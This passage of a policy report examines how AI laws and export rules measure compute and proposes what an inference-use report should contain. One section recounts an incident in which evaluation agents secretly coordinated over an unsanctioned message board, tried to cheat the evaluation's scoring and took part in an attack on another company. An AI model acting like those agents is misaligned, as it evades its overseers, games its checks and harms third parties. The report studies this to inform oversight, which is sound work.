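Such a regulation would still cover only developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, deploy, license or host other companies' models are not frontier developers. Suppose the example company licensed its model to a cloud provider that served it to customers from the provider's own chips. The office could ask the developer for the figures, but the records would be with the cloud provider, which would have no duties under the Act.

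### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports and license outside evaluators. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same training threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws, then adds two higher tiers based on money. Both apply to a developer together with its affiliates over the previous 36 months:

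- A large frontier developer has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI-related development.
- A very large frontier developer has gross revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI-related development.

The definition of AI-related development spending covers amounts attributable to "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation" and does not mention serving customers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $1.95 per H100-hour, the example company would spend about $84 million on its month of training, all of which would count, and about $940 million on its eleven months of serving, none of which would count on the natural reading. If the company instead spent those eleven months running agents on its own research, most of the $940 million probably would count, since the work is part of AI development.

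Unlike the capacity and training figures in the earlier rules, this total depends on how the company uses its chips. A company near one of the limits would have to separate its spending on development from its spending on serving, which is a rough form of inference accounting. But the bill does not require the company to report the result. The total determines which duties apply, and the company would then register by giving its names, addresses, owners and contacts, much as in New York.

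The federal bill has stronger rules on internal use than the state laws do. A large developer would have to submit "a summary of an assessment" of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary. California's law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that had made no assessment in a given quarter might argue that it had nothing to summarise. The federal wording appears to require an assessment each time, but it doesn't require developers to report the number of agents, tokens or accelerator-hours involved.

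The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to particular people, purposes or means of access. This is a strong power over inference, but the bill's reporting duties would not give the Secretary a record of how much internal use there was before the order. If an order required a developer to halve its internal use, for example, officials would first have to find out how much there had been.

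The bill would require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, which would report at least every six months. The organisation could demand unredacted records and access to systems, and its work would expressly cover internal use. Its inspectors could therefore inspect the logs showing which workloads ran on which chips. The bill's list of contents for their reports includes methods, weaknesses and recommended corrections, but no measure of use.

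The Under Secretary could require reporting of inference use for the very large tier without amending the Act, because the bill allows regulations to require further material in the inspectors' reports and further information in the reports that developers file in response. For the large tier, the Under Secretary could set the "formats" of existing reports, which is a weaker basis for requiring a new quantity.

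The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, covers the whole bill and mentions no figure for use either. It explains that the bill would override closely related state laws, naming laws in California, New York and Illinois. New York could then lose its power to add reporting requirements for developers. The summary describes an exception for state rules on the deployment and use of AI, so a state might still be able to require reports from companies that host models, depending on how courts read the exception.

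The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators to examine developers' models and practices, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model.

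Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and with ways of handling the risks of automated AI research and development. A figure for internal inference would fit there, since the speed of automated research depends partly on how many agents a company runs. Hashim mentions no such figure, but the article is short, focuses on the draft's main weaknesses, and may have left out a reporting detail.

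The account does establish that the draft would be harder to extend. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and state laws on frontier AI would be overridden. If the final text contained no duty to report inference, a later administration would probably need a new act of Congress to create one. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

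### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export rules cover hardware sold abroad, so they might show how foreign buyers use it. The broadest is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which requires licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until the department finishes rescinding it. The department had told GAO that it had begun the rescission but not completed it. GAO also found that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. The decision did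 not order the department to resume enforcement.

Licences of this kind record transfers. An official with a full set could see which foreign companies had received chips and which had received a model's weights, and so who could run the model. This is about what the 2023 order's entry on possession of weights would have shown, extended to foreign companies. The rule also revised a programme that approves foreign data centres in advance. The conditions of approval could sensibly require figures on use, but GAO's outline of the rule mentions none. Any reports due under the rule would also be an unreliable source while the department declines to enforce it.

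### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The newer export rule is narrower and contains more detail about users. It was published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, took effect the same day, and covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or less advanced chips. The department had presumed that it would refuse such exports, but now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

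To qualify, a chip must stay below limits on processing performance and on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data from memory. The bandwidth limit is often more relevant to inference. The exporter must report both figures, along with the chip's connection speed, its peak power consumption and the capacity of the memory packaged with it. The exporter must also report how many units it has shipped to US customers and show that the total performance exported to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An official could use these figures to estimate how much inference the exported chips could deliver more accurately than from operations per second alone, but they all measure capacity rather than actual use.

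The rule's most promising condition covers remote access. Many buyers of these chips will rent them out, so the exporter must give the department a list of intended remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places, or with headquarters or a parent company there. The exporter must also describe how the buyer checks its customers' identities and confirm that no military or otherwise prohibited user will have access.

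The list would contain names but no amounts. It would cover only intended users, because it is prepared for a licence application before the chips leave the United States, and the rule sets no later date for reporting who actually used them. If a Chinese cloud company named 30 customers, one might rent nearly all the chips to serve a popular model while the other 29 ran small experiments, and nothing in the list would distinguish that customer from the rest. The list would also stay the same if all 30 switched from training to inference.

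The rule mentions inference in its preamble, where the department explains that the receiving facility must "manage and limit" its rental services, "including AI model training and inference", to prevent unauthorised access. The regulation itself also bars a company renting out the chips from giving prohibited users remote access to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities", which directly restricts serving a model. A cloud company that trained a chatbot on exported H200s would break the condition if it let a military user send the chatbot questions, but it could answer any number of questions from permitted users without having to report how many.

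The department will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the exporter's certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It could, for example, examine a cloud company's access records, which would show who had logged in and perhaps for how long. But it would do so to check whether the company had kept its promises, and the rule does not specify any workload records that the company must keep.

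### The rules compared

| Instrument | Trigger | Quantity reported | Any inference field | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training threshold | Training above 10^25 operations | Cumulative training operations | None | Applies to new models since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, reach criteria | The Commission considers designating a model | No regular report; the criteria refer to numbers of business and end users | None; user counts are a weak proxy | In force |
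| EU Model Documentation Form | A signatory of the code places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Training operations, hardware days and energy; size of model | Yes, operations for one benchmark task, available to authorities on request; no total | In use; signing the code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No quantity of computation; summaries of risk | None; quarterly risk summaries cover internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
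| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | No quantity of computation; summaries of risk and company details | None, but the responsible office could probably add one | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Training above 10^26 operations; higher tiers based on revenue and development spending | No quantity of computation; summaries of risk, company details and evaluators' reports | None, but regulations could add one for very large developers | Introduced July 2026; pending |
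| Anthropic's draft bill | Applies to frontier developers; Hashim gives no threshold | Evaluators' assessments | None described by Hashim | Draft published October 2026; under revision |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Export of advanced chips or the most advanced models' weights | Transfers that need a licence | None in GAO's outline | Legally in effect in May 2026, according to GAO, but not enforced |
| H200-class chip rule | Application to export qualifying chips to China or Macau | Units shipped, chip specifications and names of intended remote users | None; restricts who may use models trained on the chips | In effect since 15 January 2026 |

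## How much use a capacity report leaves unknown

A worked example gives a sense of how much a capacity report leaves open. It uses a cluster exactly at the hardware threshold of the 2023 order, with a maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Every assumption is illustrative:

- The cluster has 100,000 accelerators, each with a maximum of 10^15 operations per second.
- Utilisation is 40 percent in training and 10 percent in serving.
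- The model has 10^11 (100 billion) active weights, meaning the weights it uses for each token.
- Each user receives 50 tokens per second.

### The chip count depends on the number format

The assumed accelerator is roughly an H100 working on 16-bit numbers. At the faster but less precise 8-bit setting, about 50,000 of them would reach the same threshold. The order, like the September 2024 proposal, did not specify the number format. Data Center Dynamics pointed out the order's omission the week President Biden signed it, and said 16-bit was the most likely reading because AI companies usually quote 16-bit performance.

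The company with 60,000 H100s in the earlier examples has a capacity of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits but only about 6 × 10^19 at 16 bits. It would therefore have had a cluster to report if capacity were measured at 8 bits, but not if it were measured at 16.

Newer chips also work on 4-bit numbers, which widens the range. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the 4-bit maximum of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second, or 10^16 per chip. About 10,000 GB200s would therefore reach the threshold at 4 bits, and about 40,000 would reach it at 16 bits, where each chip runs at a quarter of that speed.

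Companies like to advertise their computing capacity in the number format that gives the larger figure. Oracle plans a cluster of 800,000 GPUs with a maximum of 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second, but heise online's *Zettascale10* notes that this number applies only to 4-bit arithmetic. A company trying to stay below a reporting threshold would have good reason to report its lower 16-bit figure instead. A rule can avoid this problem by specifying the format, or by requiring companies to report how many chips of each type they hold so that officials can calculate the capacity.

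### Three uses, one report

Suppose the owner uses the example cluster for training. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run in about 29 days. If the run stopped after 28 days, the owner would have no training to report either.

Suppose instead that the cluster serves the model. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations under the 2N formula. At 10 percent utilisation the cluster performs 10^19 operations per second, so it generates about 5 × 10^7 tokens per second, or 500 per accelerator. That is enough for one million parallel streams at 50 tokens per second each, or about 4.3 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, generated around 19 trillion tokens a day.

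Or the owner might leave the cluster idle, perhaps while waiting for a customer or a new model, in which case the cluster generates no text.

The capacity report is the same in all three cases: one cluster, its location, and 10^20 operations per second.

Operators move hardware between inference and other uses, sometimes within a day. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces an account by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of 24 hours of its service in February 2025. DeepSeek used 278 eight-chip servers for inference at the peak and about 227 on average. At night it moved some of them to research and training, so its inference use fell while its installed capacity stayed the same.

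### How far the serving figure can move

The estimate of 5 × 10^7 tokens per second depends on the size of the model and on utilisation, and a capacity report contains neither. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5 to 30 percent for OpenAI's inference, and put GPT-5 at between 50 billion and 300 billion active weights. The best open models use fewer. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but activates only 37 billion for each token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), and Epoch AI gives 32 billion for Kimi K2.6, a more recent Chinese model. Across roughly those ranges, the same cluster would write the following numbers of tokens per second:

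| Active weights | 5 percent utilisation | 10 percent utilisation | 30 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 83 million | 170 million | 500 million |
| 100 billion | 25 million | 50 million | 150 million |
| 300 billion | 8 million | 17 million | 50 million |

The highest figure is 60 times the lowest. At 50 tokens per second for each user, the cluster could be serving anywhere from about 170,000 to about 10 million streams.

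#### Checking the assumptions against real services

DeepSeek's account is a good check because it covers a commercial service over a whole day. The company's models generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, or about 1,070 per second for each chip in use. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. If output falls in proportion to active weights, a model with 100 billion active weights would generate about 400 tokens per second per chip, compared with the 500 assumed in the example.

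The agreement is partly luck, because the example counts only the tokens a model generates and leaves out the work of processing prompts. DeepSeek's models received 608 billion input tokens that day. The company had stored results for 342 billion of them, which left 266 billion to process. With these included, the chips ran at about 20 percent of their 16-bit maximum, twice the example's assumption, and more than half of the work was processing input. Users also received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. At that slower speed, the example's total output would supply more than two million streams.

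Chips use more of their capacity when reading prompts than when writing, because they can process many prompt tokens at a time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) compares laboratory measurements of several systems running DeepSeek-R1, which has the same number of active weights as V3. When writing, the systems produced 0.93 to 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of capacity, which is a utilisation of about 7 to 10 percent under the 2N formula. When reading prompts, they reached about 28 to 33 percent. These percentages are shares of the 8-bit maximum and would be about twice as high on the 16-bit basis used for the example. Ten percent is therefore a reasonable, if slightly low, assumption for serving.

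The assumption of 50 tokens per second for each user is less certain. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs an open benchmark of inference hardware, tested DeepSeek-R1 at that speed with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that each H100 processed 74 tokens per second, counting input as well as output, and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 for each H200.

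An H200 has the same maximum arithmetic speed as an H100, so a company with H200s would report the same capacity as one with an equal number of H100s, despite the thirteenfold difference in this test. The H200 has more memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, too little for the model's 671 billion weights at one byte each, so an operator must spread each copy of the model over several servers. The software also differed slightly between the two tests, which may explain some of the gap.

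Only about a ninth of the tokens in these tests are output. At the H200's rate, 100,000 chips would generate about 11 million output tokens per second, enough for about 220,000 streams. The larger model in the example would allow fewer. One million streams is therefore plausible only if users send short prompts or accept slower replies.

#### Prompt length and speed

Prompt length alone can change a server's output by a factor of ten or more. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists results for Mixtral 8x22B on eight H100s. The server generated about 25,150 tokens per second with 128-token prompts, but 2,228 when prompts were 20,000 tokens and answers stayed about the same length.

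Epoch AI finds an even wider spread at larger scale. It modelled all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, calibrated the model against benchmark runs, and estimated that together the chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Such long prompts are no longer unusual. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) gives a median input of 140,000 tokens in a benchmark built from real coding-agent sessions, although an operator could in theory retrieve about 99 percent of a typical input from storage.

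An operator can also trade total output for faster responses to each user. Grouping many users' requests lets a chip produce more tokens each time it reads from memory, but each user waits longer for the next token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A company that introduced a premium fast service could therefore sharply reduce its cluster's token output without changing any chips.

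### Ten sites below the threshold

If the owner divided the 100,000 accelerators equally among ten data centres, each site would have 10,000 accelerators and a maximum of 10^19 operations per second. On the original assumptions, each would generate 5 million tokens per second for 100,000 users, so the ten sites together would serve as many people as the single cluster. But the order's definition covered machines in one data centre, and no site would reach the threshold, so the government would have received no report.

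The threshold makes more sense for training. One of these sites alone would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, ten times as long as the full cluster. Ten sites could share the run only if the owner built fast links between them, which serving does not require.

The sites could be far smaller than this. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that served DeepSeek's full model from 96 H100s in 12 servers. With 2,000-token prompts, it generated 22,300 tokens per second per server. The whole system's maximum 16-bit speed is about 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of the threshold. In principle, an owner could spread 100,000 accelerators over a thousand sites and still serve a large model from each. Small sites are less economical because each needs staff, power and some spare capacity for busy hours,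 so a few dozen sites is more realistic. A company might well choose that arrangement just to be near its users, without trying to avoid a report.

Lowering the threshold to 10^19 would bring in the ten sites, but it would still miss an owner with a hundred sites of 10^18 and would require many smaller companies to report. It would be better to apply the threshold to the total capacity a company owns or rents, wherever the machines are, which would bring the missing sites into the record. A company-wide total would also suit the Oracle cluster, which will be spread over several data centres and have no single address.

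### Is an upper limit enough?

There is a good case for collecting only capacity data. Sastry and colleagues point out that hardware is hard to hide and easy to count, and this applies to large-scale deployment as well as to training. They also warn that closer monitoring of computing could threaten personal privacy and expose commercial or strategic secrets. A report that gives only a location and a maximum speed carries little of that risk, because it contains nothing about customers or what they asked.

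A company cannot perform more operations than its hardware allows, and accelerators are so expensive that few owners leave them idle for long. An official who only wants to know whether a company could run a very large number of agents, perhaps to plan for an emergency, may get most of the answer from the size of its accelerator fleet.

This argument is sound in principle, but the limit is very loose. It applies to operations, whereas a government interested in the scale of deployment will usually care about tokens, agents or users. At 100 percent utilisation, the example cluster could write 500 million tokens per second from a model with 100 billion active weights, ten times the estimate for normal serving. With 10 billion active weights, the limit would be 5 billion tokens per second. An official who doesn't know the model's size can't tell which limit applies. The reported figure may also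 be lower than the maximum number of operations the cluster can perform, because a cluster of H100s rated at 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers can perform about 2 × 10^20 when it serves a model in 8-bit numbers.

Epoch AI's attempt to count OpenAI's "digital workers" shows how little a hardware figure reveals about AI use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s available for inference, converted that capacity into a token count, and combined it with a second estimate based on reported use of ChatGPT. It then divided the number of tokens by the number a person might need for a day's work. The central estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of that range comes from the difficulty of comparing tokens with human work, which no reporting rule could remove. But Epoch AI also had evidence on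 the share of chips used for inference and the number of messages sent, which an official with only a capacity report would lack.

Any estimate of output per chip also goes out of date quickly, and a capacity report would not reflect the change. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that 288 GB300 chips ran DeepSeek-R1 at about 2.49 million tokens per second in one round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 2.71 million for the same number of chips in the next round, a gain of 9 percent. Gains can be much larger when a model is new. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* credits AMD's engineers with raising their chips' performance on DeepSeek V4 more than a hundredfold in 26 days, though from a very poor start. Companies can also switch to smaller models as these catch up with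 older, larger ones.

Even if expensive chips are assumed to stay busy, capacity reports do not show what they are used for. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI shifted its compute markedly towards inference between 2024 and 2025, but capacity reports over that period would have shown only that its fleet was growing rapidly.

The company that owns a fleet often isn't the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so an owner's report would list that hardware under a cloud provider's name. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cannot establish whether their frontier laboratories use even half of it, because the companies also run cloud services and other internal systems. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.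 More accurate figures for Google's total capacity would barely narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty is about how Google divides that capacity.

Even a perfect figure for one laboratory's hardware capacity would not show which models were running on it. The million streams in the example might come from a year-old chatbot serving the public, or from agents helping the company develop its next model. Officials would need a record of the workloads to tell which. The capacity figure would still be useful alongside that record, because the reported workloads could not exceed it.

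## What an inference-use report would have to contain

Anyone drafting a rule that requires workload reporting has to choose a unit of measurement first, because the unit determines which changes in use officials can see. There are five plausible units.

| Unit | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that models read and write | The size of the model and the length of the text it works from |
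| Operations | Arithmetic performed | Time that chips spend waiting for data |
| Accelerator-hours | Hardware assigned to a workload | How hard the hardware worked |
| Energy | Electricity used by a chip or a site | Which workload used it |
| Peak parallel instances | The most copies of a model at work at one time | How fast each copy worked, and how long the peak lasted |

### How each unit can mislead

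Tokens are the closest of the five to what users receive, and developers already count them for billing. But the amount of computation per token depends on the model. If the owner of the illustrative cluster of 100,000 accelerators replaces a model of 30 billion active weights with one of 300 billion, output drops from about 14 trillion tokens a day to 1.4 trillion, even though the chips are as busy as before. An official who received only token counts would wrongly conclude that use had fallen by 90%.

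Longer texts also raise the amount of arithmetic per token, because the model's attention step relates each token to earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the term that the 2N formula leaves out as twice the product of the number of layers, the width of the attention output and the number of tokens in the context. For a model with 100 billion weights, 100 layers and a width of 10,000, this term equals 2N at a context of 100,000 tokens, so each token takes twice the arithmetic that the formula gives.

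A rule would also have to specify which tokens count. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens per response. On average, the model used all 256 on reasoning and produced no answer, so counting only answer text would give zero. The output count should therefore include reasoning tokens. Input tokens should be reported separately because processing them takes less compute than generating output. Input that the operator retrieves from storage also needs its own entry because it takes even less.

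Counting operations puts large and small models on one scale, and officials can compare the totals directly with training thresholds. But companies have to calculate operations, either from the hardware and its utilisation or from the model's design and the number of tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 training estimates. The gap is probably wider for inference, where utilisation varies more. Operations also understate how much hardware inference ties up. A chip serving at 10 percent utilisation performs a quarter of the operations of a chip training at 40 percent, but neither is available for other work.

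Accelerator-hours measure that commitment of hardware. They also have a fixed total, since 100,000 accelerators have 216 million hours in a 90-day quarter, and the company must account for all of them. But the amount of work done in an hour can vary widely. In one of Verma's tests on a single H100, energy per output token fell by a factor of 43 to 47 when the chip handled 64 requests together instead of one. Its power draw can't have fallen nearly that much, so most of the gain must have come from writing more tokens in the same time. Hours on different chips aren't equivalent either, so the return should list them by chip type. Where two jobs share a chip, the company needs a rule for dividing the hour, because common monitoring tools, as Erben and colleagues point out, cannot measure utilisation separately for each job.

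Energy has the advantage of a physical meter, but the meter at the edge of a site also records cooling, networking and ordinary servers. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) puts accelerators at 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power. A site that made its cooling more efficient would therefore report less energy for the same inference. Energy per token can also mislead. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that a chip uses energy over a whole request, some of it regardless of the answer's length. Longer answers spread that fixed part over more tokens, so a regulator who asked only for energy per token might record an improvement in a quarter when total energy use rose.

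The peak number of parallel instances is the most intuitive unit and the hardest to define. An agent that waits an hour for a program to finish uses almost no accelerator time, but it is still partway through its task. An agent may also start several other agents. A workable rule would have companies count every conversation or agent run in which the model read or wrote at least one token during a five-minute window, and report the highest count in the reporting period. The rule has to specify the length of the window, because a company that counted over a whole day would report a much larger number.

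### Which units suit which purpose

For an official who wants to know how many copies of a model are running, the best pair of figures is output tokens and peak instances, each reported by model. Output tokens alone don't show how many copies are running, because a million streams at 50 tokens per second produce as many tokens as 2.5 million streams at 20. Peak instances alone don't show whether the peak lasted five minutes or three months.

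A report would also need accelerator-hours to track a developer's use of its own models. They show what share of its hardware the company gives to its own agents instead of selling the capacity or using it for training. Spending is a poor measure of quantity because it stays the same if the internal price of a token halves while use doubles. But comparing inference spending on AI research with researchers' salaries, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests, gives a sense of how far a company relies on models in place of people.

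An environmental regulator needs each site's metered energy use, and accelerator-hours by type of work to divide that energy between training and inference. The division will be approximate because an idle chip draws less power than a busy one. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy use of inference, recommends that researchers report energy per token, token output adjusted for utilisation, and power adjusted for cooling and other overheads. These figures would help a regulator compare efficiency, but most regulators would not need all of them to track consumption.

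Totals are less useful for addressing the concern that extra inference makes a model more capable. A model with 100 billion active weights can process about five trillion tokens with 10^24 operations. Those tokens could come from a billion chats of 5,000 tokens each, or from one large team of agents working on a single problem for weeks. Only the second use would suggest a new level of capability. A drafter with this concern should ask for the operations, or at least the accelerator-hours, used by the largest single job.

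A general-purpose report should therefore require accelerator-hours, tokens and peak instances, plus one energy figure per site. Companies don't need to report total operations if they state each model's number of active weights, or the measured operations per task that the EU's documentation form already requires. Officials can then estimate operations from the token counts, using the same method for every company.

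### What to break the total down by

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. One of them, the distribution of a company's compute, is a good starting point for an inference-use report. It separates three stages of training from evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. They consider it one of the more straightforward measures for companies to track, and recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for it, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

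A distribution of compute doesn't identify the models, so an inference return would need more. Its fields would be:

- the model and version, and whether the company has released it
- internal or external use
- broad purpose
- site and chip type
- month
- total use and peak use

Developers update models often, and a line for every update would soon make the report unreadable. The rule could let companies combine released versions that share a base model on one line. But it should require a separate line for any unreleased model, however little the company uses it, because outsiders have no other way to know that it is running.

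Inference should count as internal when the model is doing the developer's own work. Whether anyone pays for it is a bad test, because developers give away a good deal of inference to outside users and researchers. Work for an affiliate should also count as internal. Otherwise, a developer could move its research agents into a subsidiary and report their inference as customer use.

For internal use, the report needs only three categories of purpose: AI research and development, evaluation and safety testing, and other company work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also suggests separating compute used for experiments that people designed and coded from compute used for experiments that AI models designed and coded. That split would reveal more about automation than any total, but it would be hard to draw because researchers and agents often design experiments together.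 The paper acknowledges that measures of this kind need more work. For external use, a developer frequently doesn't know its customers' purposes and could find out only by reading their requests. The report should therefore state how customers reached the model (through the developer's own app, its programming interface or another company's platform) instead of their purposes.

Location means the site where the model runs. A company with many small sites could report combined figures for each country, except where an environmental regulator needs local ones. The rule must still cover every site, because companies can easily spread model serving across many small sites.

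Companies could file every quarter but should give monthly figures. If use doubled every month, as Epoch AI found OpenAI's internal spending did, a quarterly total of seven units would consist of one unit in the first month, two in the second and four in the third. A company that used a steady two and a third units a month would report the same total but enter the next quarter at little more than half the monthly rate.

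### Testing the fields on a real incident

A case from July 2026 shows the uses and limits of these fields. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation of hacking skills and intended each to work alone. Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

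The model field would have been the most informative. METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. A return with a line for every unreleased model would have told officials that the research model existed and was running. The other fields would have placed the work under internal use and evaluation, in July, with a peak of perhaps several thousand agents or more. (METR gives the number launched, but not how many ran at once.)

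The whole evaluation would have been too small to stand out in a company-wide total. Most of the transcripts METR reviewed were very long, often many millions of tokens. If 30,000 agents each produced five million tokens, and the illustrative cluster ran them at 500 tokens per second per accelerator, they would have used about 83,000 accelerator-hours, less than 0.04 percent of a quarter's 216 million. The 1,200 agents on the message board would have used about 3,300. These figures are rough, because part of each transcript is text the agent read, and agents read the same text many times. But even ten times as much use would have been less than 0.4 percent of the quarter's total.

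No entry would have shown that the agents were exchanging messages, trying to cheat the evaluation's scoring or breaking into another company. The site field would have been misleading, because it gives the location of the accelerators, while the agents' actions affected Hugging Face's servers and a rented computing environment belonging to a third company. The return would also have come too late to serve as a warning, since a return for July to September is due in October at the earliest and METR published its findings on 26 August. Incident reports are the right tool for events like this.

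A return would have been useful after the incident. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. METR could not query the model and had to take the company's word that its researchers couldn't either. Later returns should show zero use for that model, and a false zero would be a misstatement to a government. A return would also supply the denominator that incident reports lack. About 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands is a few percent, and that percentage would help an official judge whether the next evaluation went better much more than the count alone.

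A return alone would not show what the agents did. To find out, METR and a colleague from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents. They estimate that this took about $400,000 of inference, which OpenAI provided free but which would still count as external use. A regulator could not do this for every evaluation, but it could use the return to choose which logs to ask for.

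### Where inference ends and training begins

The hardest thing to define in an inference-use report is the line between inference and training, because much of training now consists of running a model. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, which learned by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took about 10^11, so more than 99 percent of the computation went into generating the training material. Their low-end example is a late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, an open language model, in which developers trained the model to prefer some answers over others. Running a fixed copy of the model for comparison took about a quarter of that stage's operations.

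The Commerce Department's 2024 definition of training covers any process by which a model learns from data, but it is unclear how much of this generation that includes. Its examples in the Federal Register include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide changes to its weights. The definition also applies to a single training run rather than to everything that went into a model, so a developer that trained one model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each might have argued that neither stage exceeded the threshold of 10^26.

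The EU's method is more specific. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it. The general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer trains on synthetic data (text or other material that a model has generated) that is not public, it must include the computation used to generate that data, including any it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computation for all 100. Developers need not count evaluations or exploratory research.

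The following table shows how the two approaches treat the difficult cases. Its last column gives the line of an inference-use return where each case would appear under the rule proposed below.

| Activity | 2024 US proposal | EU method | Line in the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the final model's weights | Training | Counts | Training, weight updates |
| Generating answers during reinforcement learning | Probably training | Counts | Training, generation |
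| Generating private synthetic data for another model | Unclear | Counts, including discarded data | Training, generation |
| Generating synthetic data that becomes public | Unclear | Need not count | Training, generation |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | Not training | Need not count | Internal inference, evaluation |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Training, as a separate run | Need not count towards the "student" | Training, in the quarter when it happened |
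| Experiments that train models nobody releases | Training, as separate runs | Need not count towards the final model | Training, weight updates |

The teacher and student rows concern distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, see it as the most serious loophole in compute accounting, because a developer can use a lot of compute to train a teacher, use much less to train a student on its outputs, and report only the student's training. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of another DeepSeek model that served as a teacher. They credit a draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting teacher models. The final version excludes the compute used to train the teacher but still includes the private data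 that the teacher generates.

#### The published principles and a record of use

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles, which they designed for totals that trigger legal duties:

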